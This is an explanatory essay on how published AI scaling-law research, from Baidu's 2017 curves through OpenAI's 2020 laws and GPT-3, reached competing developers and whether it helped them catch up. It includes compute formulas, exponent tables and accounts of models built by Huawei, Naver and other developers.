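# How published AI scaling research reached competing developers, and whether it helped them catch up

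## What a published scaling result can tell a rival

Scaling research in artificial intelligence measures how a model's performance changes when its developer makes it larger, trains it on more data or uses more computing power to train it. It became part of commercial planning in 2020, when OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT, published formulas that predict a language model's performance from those three quantities. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published a correction in 2022. Since 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek has described in some detail how it trains large models cheaply. Competitors could read all of this for free. It is harder to determine whether any changes they made in response helped them catch up with the leaders than to determine which of them changed their plans.

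### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. The developer feeds the model text split into word pieces, called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper with the formulas, uses N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens.

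The loss is the score that training is meant to lower. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each correct token, with the minus sign dropped, averaged over a body of text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent. A loss of zero would mean that the model predicted every token correctly with complete certainty, which is impossible with real text.

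Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for it. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4N. A token therefore costs about 6N operations, and a whole run costs

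C ≈ 6 × N × D.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10²³ because it uses a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. It leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another because they typically make up less than a tenth of the total.

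For a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, N in the rule must count only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly ten times as much as GPT-3's. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 18.

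With this formula, an outsider can work out how much compute a competitor used to train a model from two published numbers, the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. The formula also shows that, for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less data. Brown and colleagues list a small version of GPT-3 with 2.65 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, and RoBERTa-Large, which Facebook released in 2019, with 355 million parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The two training runs used nearly the same amount of compute. The compute-optimal split between size and data is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

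Loss falls with scale along a power law, so multiplying the size by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, provided that data is not the constraint. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, puts the gain from each doubling of model or dataset at only a few percent. Returns therefore diminish quickly, and at Kaplan's rate a developer would need about 9,000 times as many parameters to halve the loss by size alone. But a power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can train a few dozen small models for little money and extend the line through their results to estimate roughly what loss a model a thousand times larger would reach, before paying to train it.

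A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but customers buy a model for what it can do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, meaning hard metrics such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in practice. Performance improves smoothly, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to forecast. A rival that trusts a published scaling law therefore still has to guess which problems a model with lower loss will solve.

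### Four things a paper can convey

The simplest lesson a rival can take from a published scaling result is that more scale will improve its models. Kaplan and colleagues reported power laws that held over more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of deviation at the upper end. A rival who believes the result has a reason to buy more chips.

A scaling result can also give a rival more specific guidance on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), DeepMind's correction to earlier scaling work, concluded that a developer who doubles a model's parameters should also double its training tokens.

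A paper can also explain the engineering, meaning how to build the model and train it efficiently. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes doing arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which saves time and memory, and a scheduling method that runs most of the communication between chips at the same time as computation.

Lastly, a paper can show that a result is achievable. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contained almost nothing about the model's architecture, data or algorithms, as Pilz and colleagues point out, but every competitor learned from it that someone had built a model that good.

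Rivals can pick up some of these contents more easily than others. They can learn that a result is achievable from a product demonstration or a rumour, without a paper. A budget rule fits in a sentence, so someone who overhears it at a conference gets most of its value. Training methods take many pages to describe, and the reader still needs engineers who can make them work on different machines.

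Most papers mix engineering details with evidence that scaling works. The GPT-3 paper gave the layer counts, batch sizes and learning rates of eight models, but its demonstration that scaling works may have mattered most. OpenAI withheld the model itself, partly because it thought a model so expensive to train was the hardest thing for bad actors to recreate. Some researchers, whom Ben Cottier of the think tank Rethink Priorities quotes in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, argued that the paper was more dangerous than the model because it showed onlookers what they could achieve with a large amount of compute.

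### Why the same paper is worth more to some readers

Pilz and colleagues divide developers by what they can spend into large investors who push the frontier, secondary actors with substantial but smaller budgets, and individuals or academic groups with little compute. They describe two effects of an advance in efficiency that reaches all of these groups at once. Each developer can reach a given level of performance for less money, which they call the access effect, and a higher level for the same money, which they call the performance effect. A secondary actor can therefore match the leader's earlier performance, but by then the leader has used the same advance to improve further.

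The prices they cite are consistent with this. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. Meanwhile, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million.

The model assumes that an advance reaches everyone at once, which is roughly an assumption of prompt publication. Under this assumption, publication does not by itself close the gap between leader and followers. It keeps the gap from growing as it would if the leader kept the advance private, a case that Pilz and colleagues consider when they relax the assumption. The performance gap narrows only when the leader reaches a ceiling beyond which further improvement is not useful. Published papers can therefore leave followers better off than secrecy would have, but still as far behind as before.

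How much a published scaling result helps a developer depends on its experience and existing knowledge as well as its budget. A developer near the front already has chips, data and experienced engineers. Learning that scaling up improves performance may help it a great deal, but only if it hadn't already found this privately. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, from 2022, Cottier judged that Google and DeepMind had lacked this insight before GPT-3. A well-funded newcomer can see from the leader's products that scaling works, and it can buy chips, but it has never run a training job across thousands of them. Published learning rates and accounts of what went wrong help it avoid failed runs. A group without compute can't use even a complete training recipe, so it gains more from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

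Some experimental evidence suggests that algorithmic advances give larger gains to developers with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The paper also calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan's division of the compute budget to Hoffmann's. The two rules perform almost alike at the small scales Kaplan's team tested, but the gap widens as budgets grow. By the compute levels of 2023, switching was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute. On those figures, a university group training small models would have gained almost nothing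 in its own runs by applying Hoffmann's result.

However, the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the figures for frontier budgets are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large scale but offers another explanation: developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were working on large runs. If so, people forced to work with limited compute might find methods that suit small budgets.

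### What would show that a paper had influence

A citation shows that somebody read a paper, or at least knew of it, but not that they did what it recommends. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), by the research collective BigScience, describes test models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 112 billion tokens, which it says is significantly above the optimum of Kaplan and colleagues. BigScience explained that it departed from that optimum because it needed small models good enough to measure. The same paper says that BigScience did follow GPT-3's published hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training.

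To show that a developer used a published scaling result, one needs a changed plan for a training run, a stated reason for a training decision, or a dated comparison of the developer's practice before and after publication. Brown and colleagues give such a reason when they write that Kaplan's analysis led them to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. This is clear evidence of use, but not by a rival, since Kaplan and McCandlish worked on both papers.

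A table in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper provides a useful baseline for comparing training practices before and after its publication. As of early 2022, GPT-3, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher had each been trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion, although their sizes ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters. If the same developers later trained on trillions of tokens, Hoffmann's paper is one possible explanation. The comparison has to use the dates of the training runs rather than the dates of publication. DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, but the model card dates it to December 2020, so using the paper's date would place the model a year too late.

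Even if a rival clearly used a paper, the paper may not have mattered, because the rival might have found the same thing alone a month later or heard it from a new colleague. A paper's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had nobody published it, and the latter can only be estimated. Cottier's 90 per cent interval for how long other developers would have needed to find GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it runs from one month to eighteen. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their factor of 3.7 is not causal evidence, because it assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule and then Hoffmann's, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they did. A paper can also influence rivals without helping them. Hoffmann's team argued that developers trained on 300 billion tokens because they followed Kaplan and the GPT-3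 set-up, and that this left their models undertrained. If the team is right, several rivals were worse off for using a published result.

Cottier's study also supplies names for the routes by which a developer comes to possess something that another developer had first, whether a trained model, code, a dataset or an idea:

- Open publication: the original authors make the thing public, or allow somebody else to.
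- Replication: a developer trains a model from scratch with an identical architecture and comes within 2 per cent of the original on the same benchmarks. Cottier calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary.
- Incremental research: a developer makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets something comparable or better.
- Multiple discovery: two developers reach the same idea or result independently.

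One route can lead to another. A laboratory might publish an idea, and a competitor that wants to surpass the original rather than copy it might build a somewhat different model on the same principle, which counts as incremental research. Multiple discovery differs from the other routes because nothing passes between the two developers. Cottier includes it to help judge how much publication mattered, since if a second group was about to reach the same result anyway, publication can have sped it up only a little. He leaves out staff leaks and espionage, which did not seem to him to have played a part by 2022.

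## Scaling regularities found before 2020

Researchers were fitting power laws to neural networks long before OpenAI published its formulas in January 2020. Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, did so in 1993. Training one network on 60,000 examples could take them three weeks, and they wanted to predict from smaller samples which design would do best on the full set. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) credits them with the first paper to describe the error of a multilayer network as

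y = a × xᵇ + c,

where x is the number of training examples and y is the error on examples the network has not seen. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls as x grows, towards a floor c that more data cannot remove.

In 2001, Banko and Brill at Microsoft trained programs to choose between easily confused words and found that errors kept falling as they used larger samples of a billion-word corpus. Sun and colleagues at Google found in 2017 that image classifiers also improve with more data, though they described the improvement as logarithmic rather than a power law. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) dates the study of power laws in model size to at least the 1980s, but credits a team at Baidu, the Chinese search company, with bringing the pattern to a contemporary audience.

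### Baidu's measurements of 2017

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured how error falls as the training set grows in German-to-English translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each training set and took samples from it, each about twice as large as the one before. They trained models of many sizes on each sample and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out data. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs).

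The researchers searched for the best model size for each amount of training data because a model of fixed size eventually stops improving as data is added. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. With the best model size for each amount of data, error kept falling as the data increased.

The team found a power law in every task, but the exponents differed greatly. The last two columns of the table below follow arithmetically from the exponents, assuming that the curve continues and that the error is still far from its floor.

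| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | Loss per word | −0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |
| Language modelling, characters | Loss per character | −0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
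| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |

Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, so extra data improved real systems much less than theorists expected, and it improved language models least. Kaplan and colleagues later measured an exponent of −0.095 for dataset size, very close to Baidu's exponent for character-level language models, although the two teams counted data in different units.

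Baidu's team also found that a better design lowers the curve without making it steeper. They compared LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, with recurrent highway networks, which do the same with a different internal structure. The exponents agreed to within about 1 per cent. Increasing the LSTM's layers from two to four made it 1.5 per cent less accurate and left the relative gain from more data unchanged. Changing the optimisation procedure lowered the character models' loss by about 5 per cent across the range of dataset sizes. At that slope, achieving the same reduction by adding data would require about 1.7 times as much data.

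This gave companies a reason to spend on scale. More data brings a gain of predictable size each time, while a new design brings a single gain and depends on someone having a good idea. But the language experiments compared only recurrent networks. In later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, which suggests that some design changes alter the slope of the scaling curve.

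The team also found that the best model size grew more slowly than the amount of data. When the number of words doubled, the best model had about 1.6 times as many parameters.

### A formula for model size and data together

Baidu's method needed a costly search at every dataset size, including the largest. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, set out to avoid this. The group, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fixed a rule in advance for making a network wider and left the other settings alone. For each of nine datasets, six of images and three of text, they trained between 42 and 49 combinations of model size and data size. The core of the formula they fitted is

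error ≈ a/nᵅ + b/mᵝ + c,

where n is the amount of data and m the number of parameters. The first term is the error due to too little data, the second is the error due to too small a model, and c is the floor. If a developer increases only the data, the second term stays where it is and the error levels off, as it did in Baidu's small speech models. A further adjustment covers very small models and datasets, where the network does no better than guessing. DeepMind fitted a formula of the same basic shape in 2022.

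The group tested the formula by fitting it to small training runs, with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the data, and using it to predict the results of larger ones. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and by 0.5 per cent on 100 million words of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia test used a transformer with 41 million parameters at full size.

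Rosenfeld and colleagues also noted that training compute is proportional to m × n. Reaching a given error with the least compute therefore means choosing the m and n that reach it with the smallest product. By calculus, this happens when α × a/nᵅ equals β × b/mᵝ, so the two avoidable parts of the error should stay in a fixed proportion. The paper states the minimisation problem but does not work out a training budget from it.

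*One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019), by a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, recommended aiming for 5 training tokens per parameter. Komatsuzaki trained transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters and compared them at equal compute, taken as parameters multiplied by training steps. The best results came at between 1.8 and 11.5 tokens per parameter. A fixed ratio means that model size and data grow in proportion, as Hoffmann's team also concluded three years later, though Komatsuzaki tested only three model sizes. By Komatsuzaki's count, GPT-2, OpenAI's model of early 2019, had processed at least 106 tokens per parameter, many of them repeats. Komatsuzaki advised training larger models on fewer tokens, without repeating any text, and thought this might cut training costs tenfold.

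By the end of 2019, outsiders could read about transformers, training compute and a rule for dividing a compute budget, but only in separate papers and at small scale. Baidu's 2017 paper used no transformers and treated compute as a quantity to derive from the data and model curves. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the size of Komatsuzaki's largest, on up to 23 billion tokens. They fitted loss to compute directly and used the fits to derive how the best model size grows with the budget. GPT-3 followed in May 2020, and none of the earlier papers had a comparable demonstration.

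### Why the Baidu result moved so few budgets

Baidu published its curves two and a half years before GPT-3, yet it did not build a language model of that size before OpenAI did. Its reasons have to be inferred, but some of the same researchers found that the curves had discouraging implications. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) collected accuracy targets from experts and calculated what reaching them would require. Datasets would have to grow 33 to 971 times and models 6.6 to 456 times, with language needing the most data. Training would take decades to centuries on the systems then available.

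The same paper predicted models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but it recommended that chip designers build processors with much more memory for recurrent networks. OpenAI instead scaled up transformers, which make better use of existing chips because they process the tokens of a passage in parallel during training.

The Baidu papers also gave no example of a language model that had become useful for new tasks by growing, so readers still had to guess what a model with a lower loss would be able to do. In *Scaling hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen writes that the idea that larger networks become more intelligent was unpopular and hard to prove before somebody had built one.

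Some practitioners took a more modest lesson from the work. A blog post by the medical-imaging company Aidoc, *New Evidence Points to a Potentially Superior Deep Learning Project Management Strategy*, presented Baidu's finding as a way to manage projects. That was a fair reading, because the 2017 paper recommended using its curves to find faults in training, decide whether to collect more data and test new designs on small samples.

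Cautious readers also had statistical reasons to hold back. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, criticized studies of deep networks for not testing the power law statistically or comparing it with other formulas. It also noted that Baidu's curves appeared only after heavy tuning at each sample size, and it called the power law no more than "a good candidate learning curve model". These objections concern the curve's exact shape, but a developer deciding whether to build a larger model mainly needed to know that the error would keep falling, and there was already good evidence for that. The cost and the lack of a demonstration seem to explain the hesitation better.

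### The argument from multiple discovery

In *Focus on the future learn from the past*, Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning team and later led AI research at Baidu, calls the Baidu result a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws. If several groups were finding the same thing, publishing it may only have let rivals learn it sooner. For GPT-3, Cottier estimates the difference at one to eighteen months.

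The argument depends on the discoveries being independent, and most were not. Komatsuzaki built on Baidu's 2017 paper, used the same language dataset and checked the new exponent against Baidu's. Rosenfeld's group called that paper the work most relevant to their own. Kaplan and colleagues described Baidu's two papers as perhaps the closest to theirs, and Dario Amodei, who guided their project, had earlier worked at Baidu. He has said that he noticed there in late 2014 that speech models improved with more data, larger size and longer training, according to Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a reposted news article. If Baidu had kept its 2017 results private, two of these papers would have lost their starting point, but Amodei would still have known about the pattern in speech models.

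It is more likely that two groups independently discovered the joint formula for model size and data. Rosenfeld's group posted their paper in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's, but Kaplan and colleagues state in a footnote that Rosenfeld's paper appeared after they had completed their own work. Both groups could build on Baidu's paper, though.

The Bell Labs and Baidu findings look more independent of each other, because Baidu's 2017 paper does not cite Cortes's 1993 work, though the team may still have known about it. If Baidu did rediscover the result, it did so 24 years later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that another group always finds a result within months. The computers and datasets of 1993 gave researchers little reason to pursue the curve further, so how soon a second group finds a result depends partly on when the result becomes useful.

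The papers also disagreed about how to scale. If a developer doubled the size of a language model, Baidu's figures implied about 2.7 times as much data, Komatsuzaki's rule twice as much and Kaplan's about 1.7 times as much. The questions differed slightly, since Komatsuzaki was minimising training compute while the other two estimated how much data suits a model of a given size, but someone planning a training run would still have got different advice from each. Multiple discovery is therefore a good argument about the general pattern, that error falls smoothly with scale, but a poor one about how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, because others had not already reached OpenAI's answer.

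Finding a curve may also not count as rediscovery if nobody acts on it. Arguably it does, because a group that has the curve can move quickly once computing becomes cheap enough. Baidu's 2019 paper notes that Google had already spoken of training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. Other companies may also have measured such curves without publishing them, a possibility that arises again with DeepMind's 2022 result. But Baidu's curve was public from December 2017, and nobody outside OpenAI had trained a model as large as GPT-3 by May 2020. The earlier papers show that others could find the pattern, but give little indication of when anyone else would have paid for a model of that size.

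## OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a compute budget, based on a wide range of training runs at OpenAI.

### The training runs

The team trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. A standard run updated the parameters 250,000 times, using a batch of about 524,000 tokens each time, so a model trained on the whole collection went through it nearly six times.

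The parameter counts leave out embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. When the team included them, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers in a model as well as its size. Without them, models of different depths fell on a single curve.

The researchers also varied the shape of a model while holding its parameter count fixed. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few per cent. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. A developer could therefore settle a model's size first and then choose a shape to suit the hardware. OpenAI did this a few months later with GPT-3, choosing shapes that spread the work efficiently across its chips. Brown and colleagues cited the January result as evidence that this would have little effect on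 the loss.

### Three power laws

The main results are three formulas for the loss. The last two columns of the table follow from the exponents.

| What limits the model | Loss | Fall in loss when it doubles | Fall in loss when it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Tokens (D) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute (C), in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% | 11% |

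A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each formula applies only when the other quantities are not limiting the model's performance. To measure the effect of parameters, the team trained models on the whole dataset until they had almost stopped improving. For tokens, they trained one design with about 700 million parameters on samples of different sizes and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. For compute, they looked for the model that reached the lowest loss with each amount of compute, then corrected for batch size.

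The loss on books, Wikipedia and general web pages fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2, so the pattern held even when the test text differed in kind from the training text. The formulas from Kaplan's team, unlike the one from Rosenfeld's group, have no floor for the loss, although the team knew that the curves had to level off somewhere.

### Large models, stopped early

To get from these curves to a spending rule, the team needed to know how the loss falls during a run. They fitted

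loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76,

where S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size. The first term is the loss that a model of that size would reach with unlimited training. The second is the extra loss that remains because training stopped.

Suppose a developer with a fixed compute budget makes the model 1 per cent larger. Each update then takes 1 per cent more compute, so the model gets about 1 per cent fewer updates. The first term, which is the loss the model would eventually reach, falls by 0.077 per cent. The second term, which is the excess loss left when training stops, rises by 0.76 per cent. These changes cancel when the second term is about a tenth of the first, and the loss is then as low as the budget allows. Training should therefore stop while the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach.

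Kaplan's team took it as typical for developers to train a model until its loss was 2 per cent above its converged value. They calculated that a developer who stopped at 10 per cent would need a model 2.7 times as large, but could reach the same loss with about an eighth of the updates and 65 per cent less compute.

Combining this result with measurements of the best batch size gave the allocation rule:

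N grows as C^0.73, and D grows as C^0.27.

With ten times the compute, the developer should train a model with about 5.4 times the parameters (10^0.73) on about 1.9 times the tokens (10^0.27). With a thousand times the compute, the model should have about 155 times the parameters and train on about 6.5 times the tokens. The number of updates barely changes, because nearly all the extra tokens go into larger batches, which many chips can process at once.

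A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the rule's optimal size needed at most 20 per cent more compute to train to the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model might be worth the extra training compute because it needs less compute to run afterwards.

The advice is compatible with the power laws, although, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, it seems at first to contradict them because the exponent for data is larger than the exponent for parameters. The data exponent applies when a developer is short of text and trains until the model stops improving. A developer who is short of compute benefits more from a larger model, because larger models learn more from each token. The smallest models in the study needed almost a hundred times as many tokens as the largest to reach the same loss.

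Kaplan and colleagues also found that their formulas conflict at larger scales. Under the allocation rule, the number of tokens grows slowly as compute increases, and the data formula sets a minimum loss for that many tokens. The compute formula eventually predicts a loss below that minimum. The two predictions meet at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though the team thought each figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point.

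"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also lists other weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers had no theory that explained the laws, and they had not tried higher learning rates in runs that stopped early, the kind they recommended. A careful reader in 2020 thus had grounds to trust the general trend more than the exact split between parameters and tokens, which DeepMind overturned in 2022.

### How GPT-3 used the rule

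Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the scaling study, predicted that a giant language model would keep improving and used the scaling laws to guide decisions about model size and data, according to the list of contributions in Brown and colleagues.

OpenAI departed from earlier practice by making GPT-3 much larger relative to its training data. The largest version of T5, a Google model of 2019, had 11 billion parameters and processed a trillion tokens. GPT-3 used nearly ten times as much compute, but it had 16 times as many parameters and processed less than a third as many tokens. OpenAI had more text available. It had prepared about 500 billion tokens, four-fifths of them from filtered web pages, and GPT-3 was trained on less than half of those web pages. It processed Wikipedia more than three times because OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it considered better.

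OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly. For the compute that GPT-3 used, the fitted formula in the January paper gives a model of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the correction for batch size, and only 100 to 170 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Kaplan's team had mentioned hardware limits as a common reason for training smaller models for longer, and that may have applied here. OpenAI also trained all eight models in the GPT-3 series, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens. This made the sizes easy to compare, but it means OpenAI did not use the rule to calculate the number of tokens for each model.

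GPT-3's training run tested the laws well beyond the range in which OpenAI had fitted them. It took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a third of the compute at which the formulas conflict and within the margin of error of that estimate. Brown and colleagues found that the loss continued to follow the power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight bend.

Kaplan's team had left open whether a lower loss would make a model better at useful tasks. Some researchers doubted that larger models would help much. They pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, where one recent doubling of model size had raised the record by only 1.5 percentage points. GPT-3 answered 76 per cent correctly, 8 points above the record, and 86 per cent when the prompt included some solved examples.

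Giving a model examples in the prompt, known as few-shot learning, requires no further training. With this method GPT-3 also scored 71 per cent on a trivia test, ahead of a system that was trained for the task and could look up documents. It remained weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another and on some reading comprehension tests, but performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly across the eight model sizes.

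### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

Someone who wanted to copy GPT-3 could learn a good deal from the paper. It gives the models' sizes and learning rates, the optimiser settings, the schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate, the share of each source in the training data and the method of filtering web pages. An appendix gives the compute used to train each model.

OpenAI withheld the trained parameters and the training code. It identified two of its training data sources only as collections of books from the internet. Brown and colleagues reported using Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster and splitting the model within and across its layers, but did not give the number of chips or the length of the training run.

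These engineering details mattered more for GPT-3 than they had for GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, quotes Connor Leahy, who tried to reproduce both models. Leahy said that GPT-2 generally fitted on a single chip and could be built by plugging parts together, while GPT-3 had to run across many machines, which created difficult engineering problems he could not have solved alone.

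The January paper supplied two of the four kinds of content a paper can convey: an argument that scaling up is worthwhile and a rule for dividing a compute budget. The GPT-3 paper supplied the third, a demonstration, and its published settings covered part of the fourth, the engineering.

It is debatable how new the demonstration was. Before GPT-3, the largest language models had already grown from 100 million parameters to 17 billion in about two years, with Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each setting a record in turn. Leahy therefore probably overstated the case when he told Shevlane that people widely considered scaling a silly thing to do before GPT-3. OpenAI's contribution was to increase model size tenfold in one step and show that the resulting model could handle many tasks without separate training for each.

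### The delayed paper

OpenAI also delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper. A staff member whom Shevlane calls Cameron told him, "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out." Cameron linked the delay to worries about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, without explaining them. Shevlane infers from the wider debate that the worry was that such systems would arrive before anyone knew how to make them safe. Cameron also said that the delay hardly counted because it lasted only months, and that waiting was stressful because another laboratory might publish first.

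This account comes from one anonymous employee and gives no exact length for the delay. Cameron recalled that OpenAI researchers started building an internal tool for trying out the company's larger models in about January 2020. If GPT-3 was among them by then, OpenAI had the model at about the time it published the scaling laws. Rivals could then read the argument for a very large model, and a rule for planning one, about four months before they could read that OpenAI had built it.

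According to Cameron, OpenAI also tried to avoid attention by releasing "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. It published no accompanying blog post and gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing. This might have kept the result out of the newspapers, but it is unlikely to have hidden much from rival laboratories, whose researchers could read the tables.

OpenAI soon advertised the model itself. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3 through an interface that let customers send it text and receive its output without obtaining the parameters. Early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and Shevlane found that searches for the model's name peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper appeared.

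## How other developers responded, 2020–2021

OpenAI's rivals took nearly a year to announce anything comparable to GPT-3. On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern Branwen pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that nobody else had announced a model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG. That model had 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-3. Branwen counted only dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. From April 2021 large dense models appeared every few months, most of them built outside the United States. In May 2022 Meta released a deliberate replica of GPT-3.

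| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Completed December 2020, published December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 207 billion | 317 billion (uncertain) | 1.5 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
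| HyperCLOVA | Naver | September 2021 | 82 billion | 300 billion | 3.7 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |

### What the developers borrowed

Huawei wanted a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) explain in *PanGu-α* that OpenAI offered only limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English. They worried that some model designs would learn slowly or fail at hundreds of billions of parameters, so they chose a transformer that predicts the next token, citing GPT-3 and their own preliminary experiments. They also adopted OpenAI's method of scoring web pages for quality, but used Huawei's own chips and training software.

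Naver, the South Korean search company, had a similar reason, since Korean made up less than 0.02 per cent of the characters in GPT-3's training data. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how Naver used GPT-3's design to train six small models close in size to OpenAI's, and then models of 39 and 82 billion parameters. OpenAI had tested nothing between 13 and 175 billion, and Naver thought models in this range would be more practical to run. The team also checked the scaling law on its own models and found that loss on encyclopedia text outside the training data fell as models grew and trained for longer.

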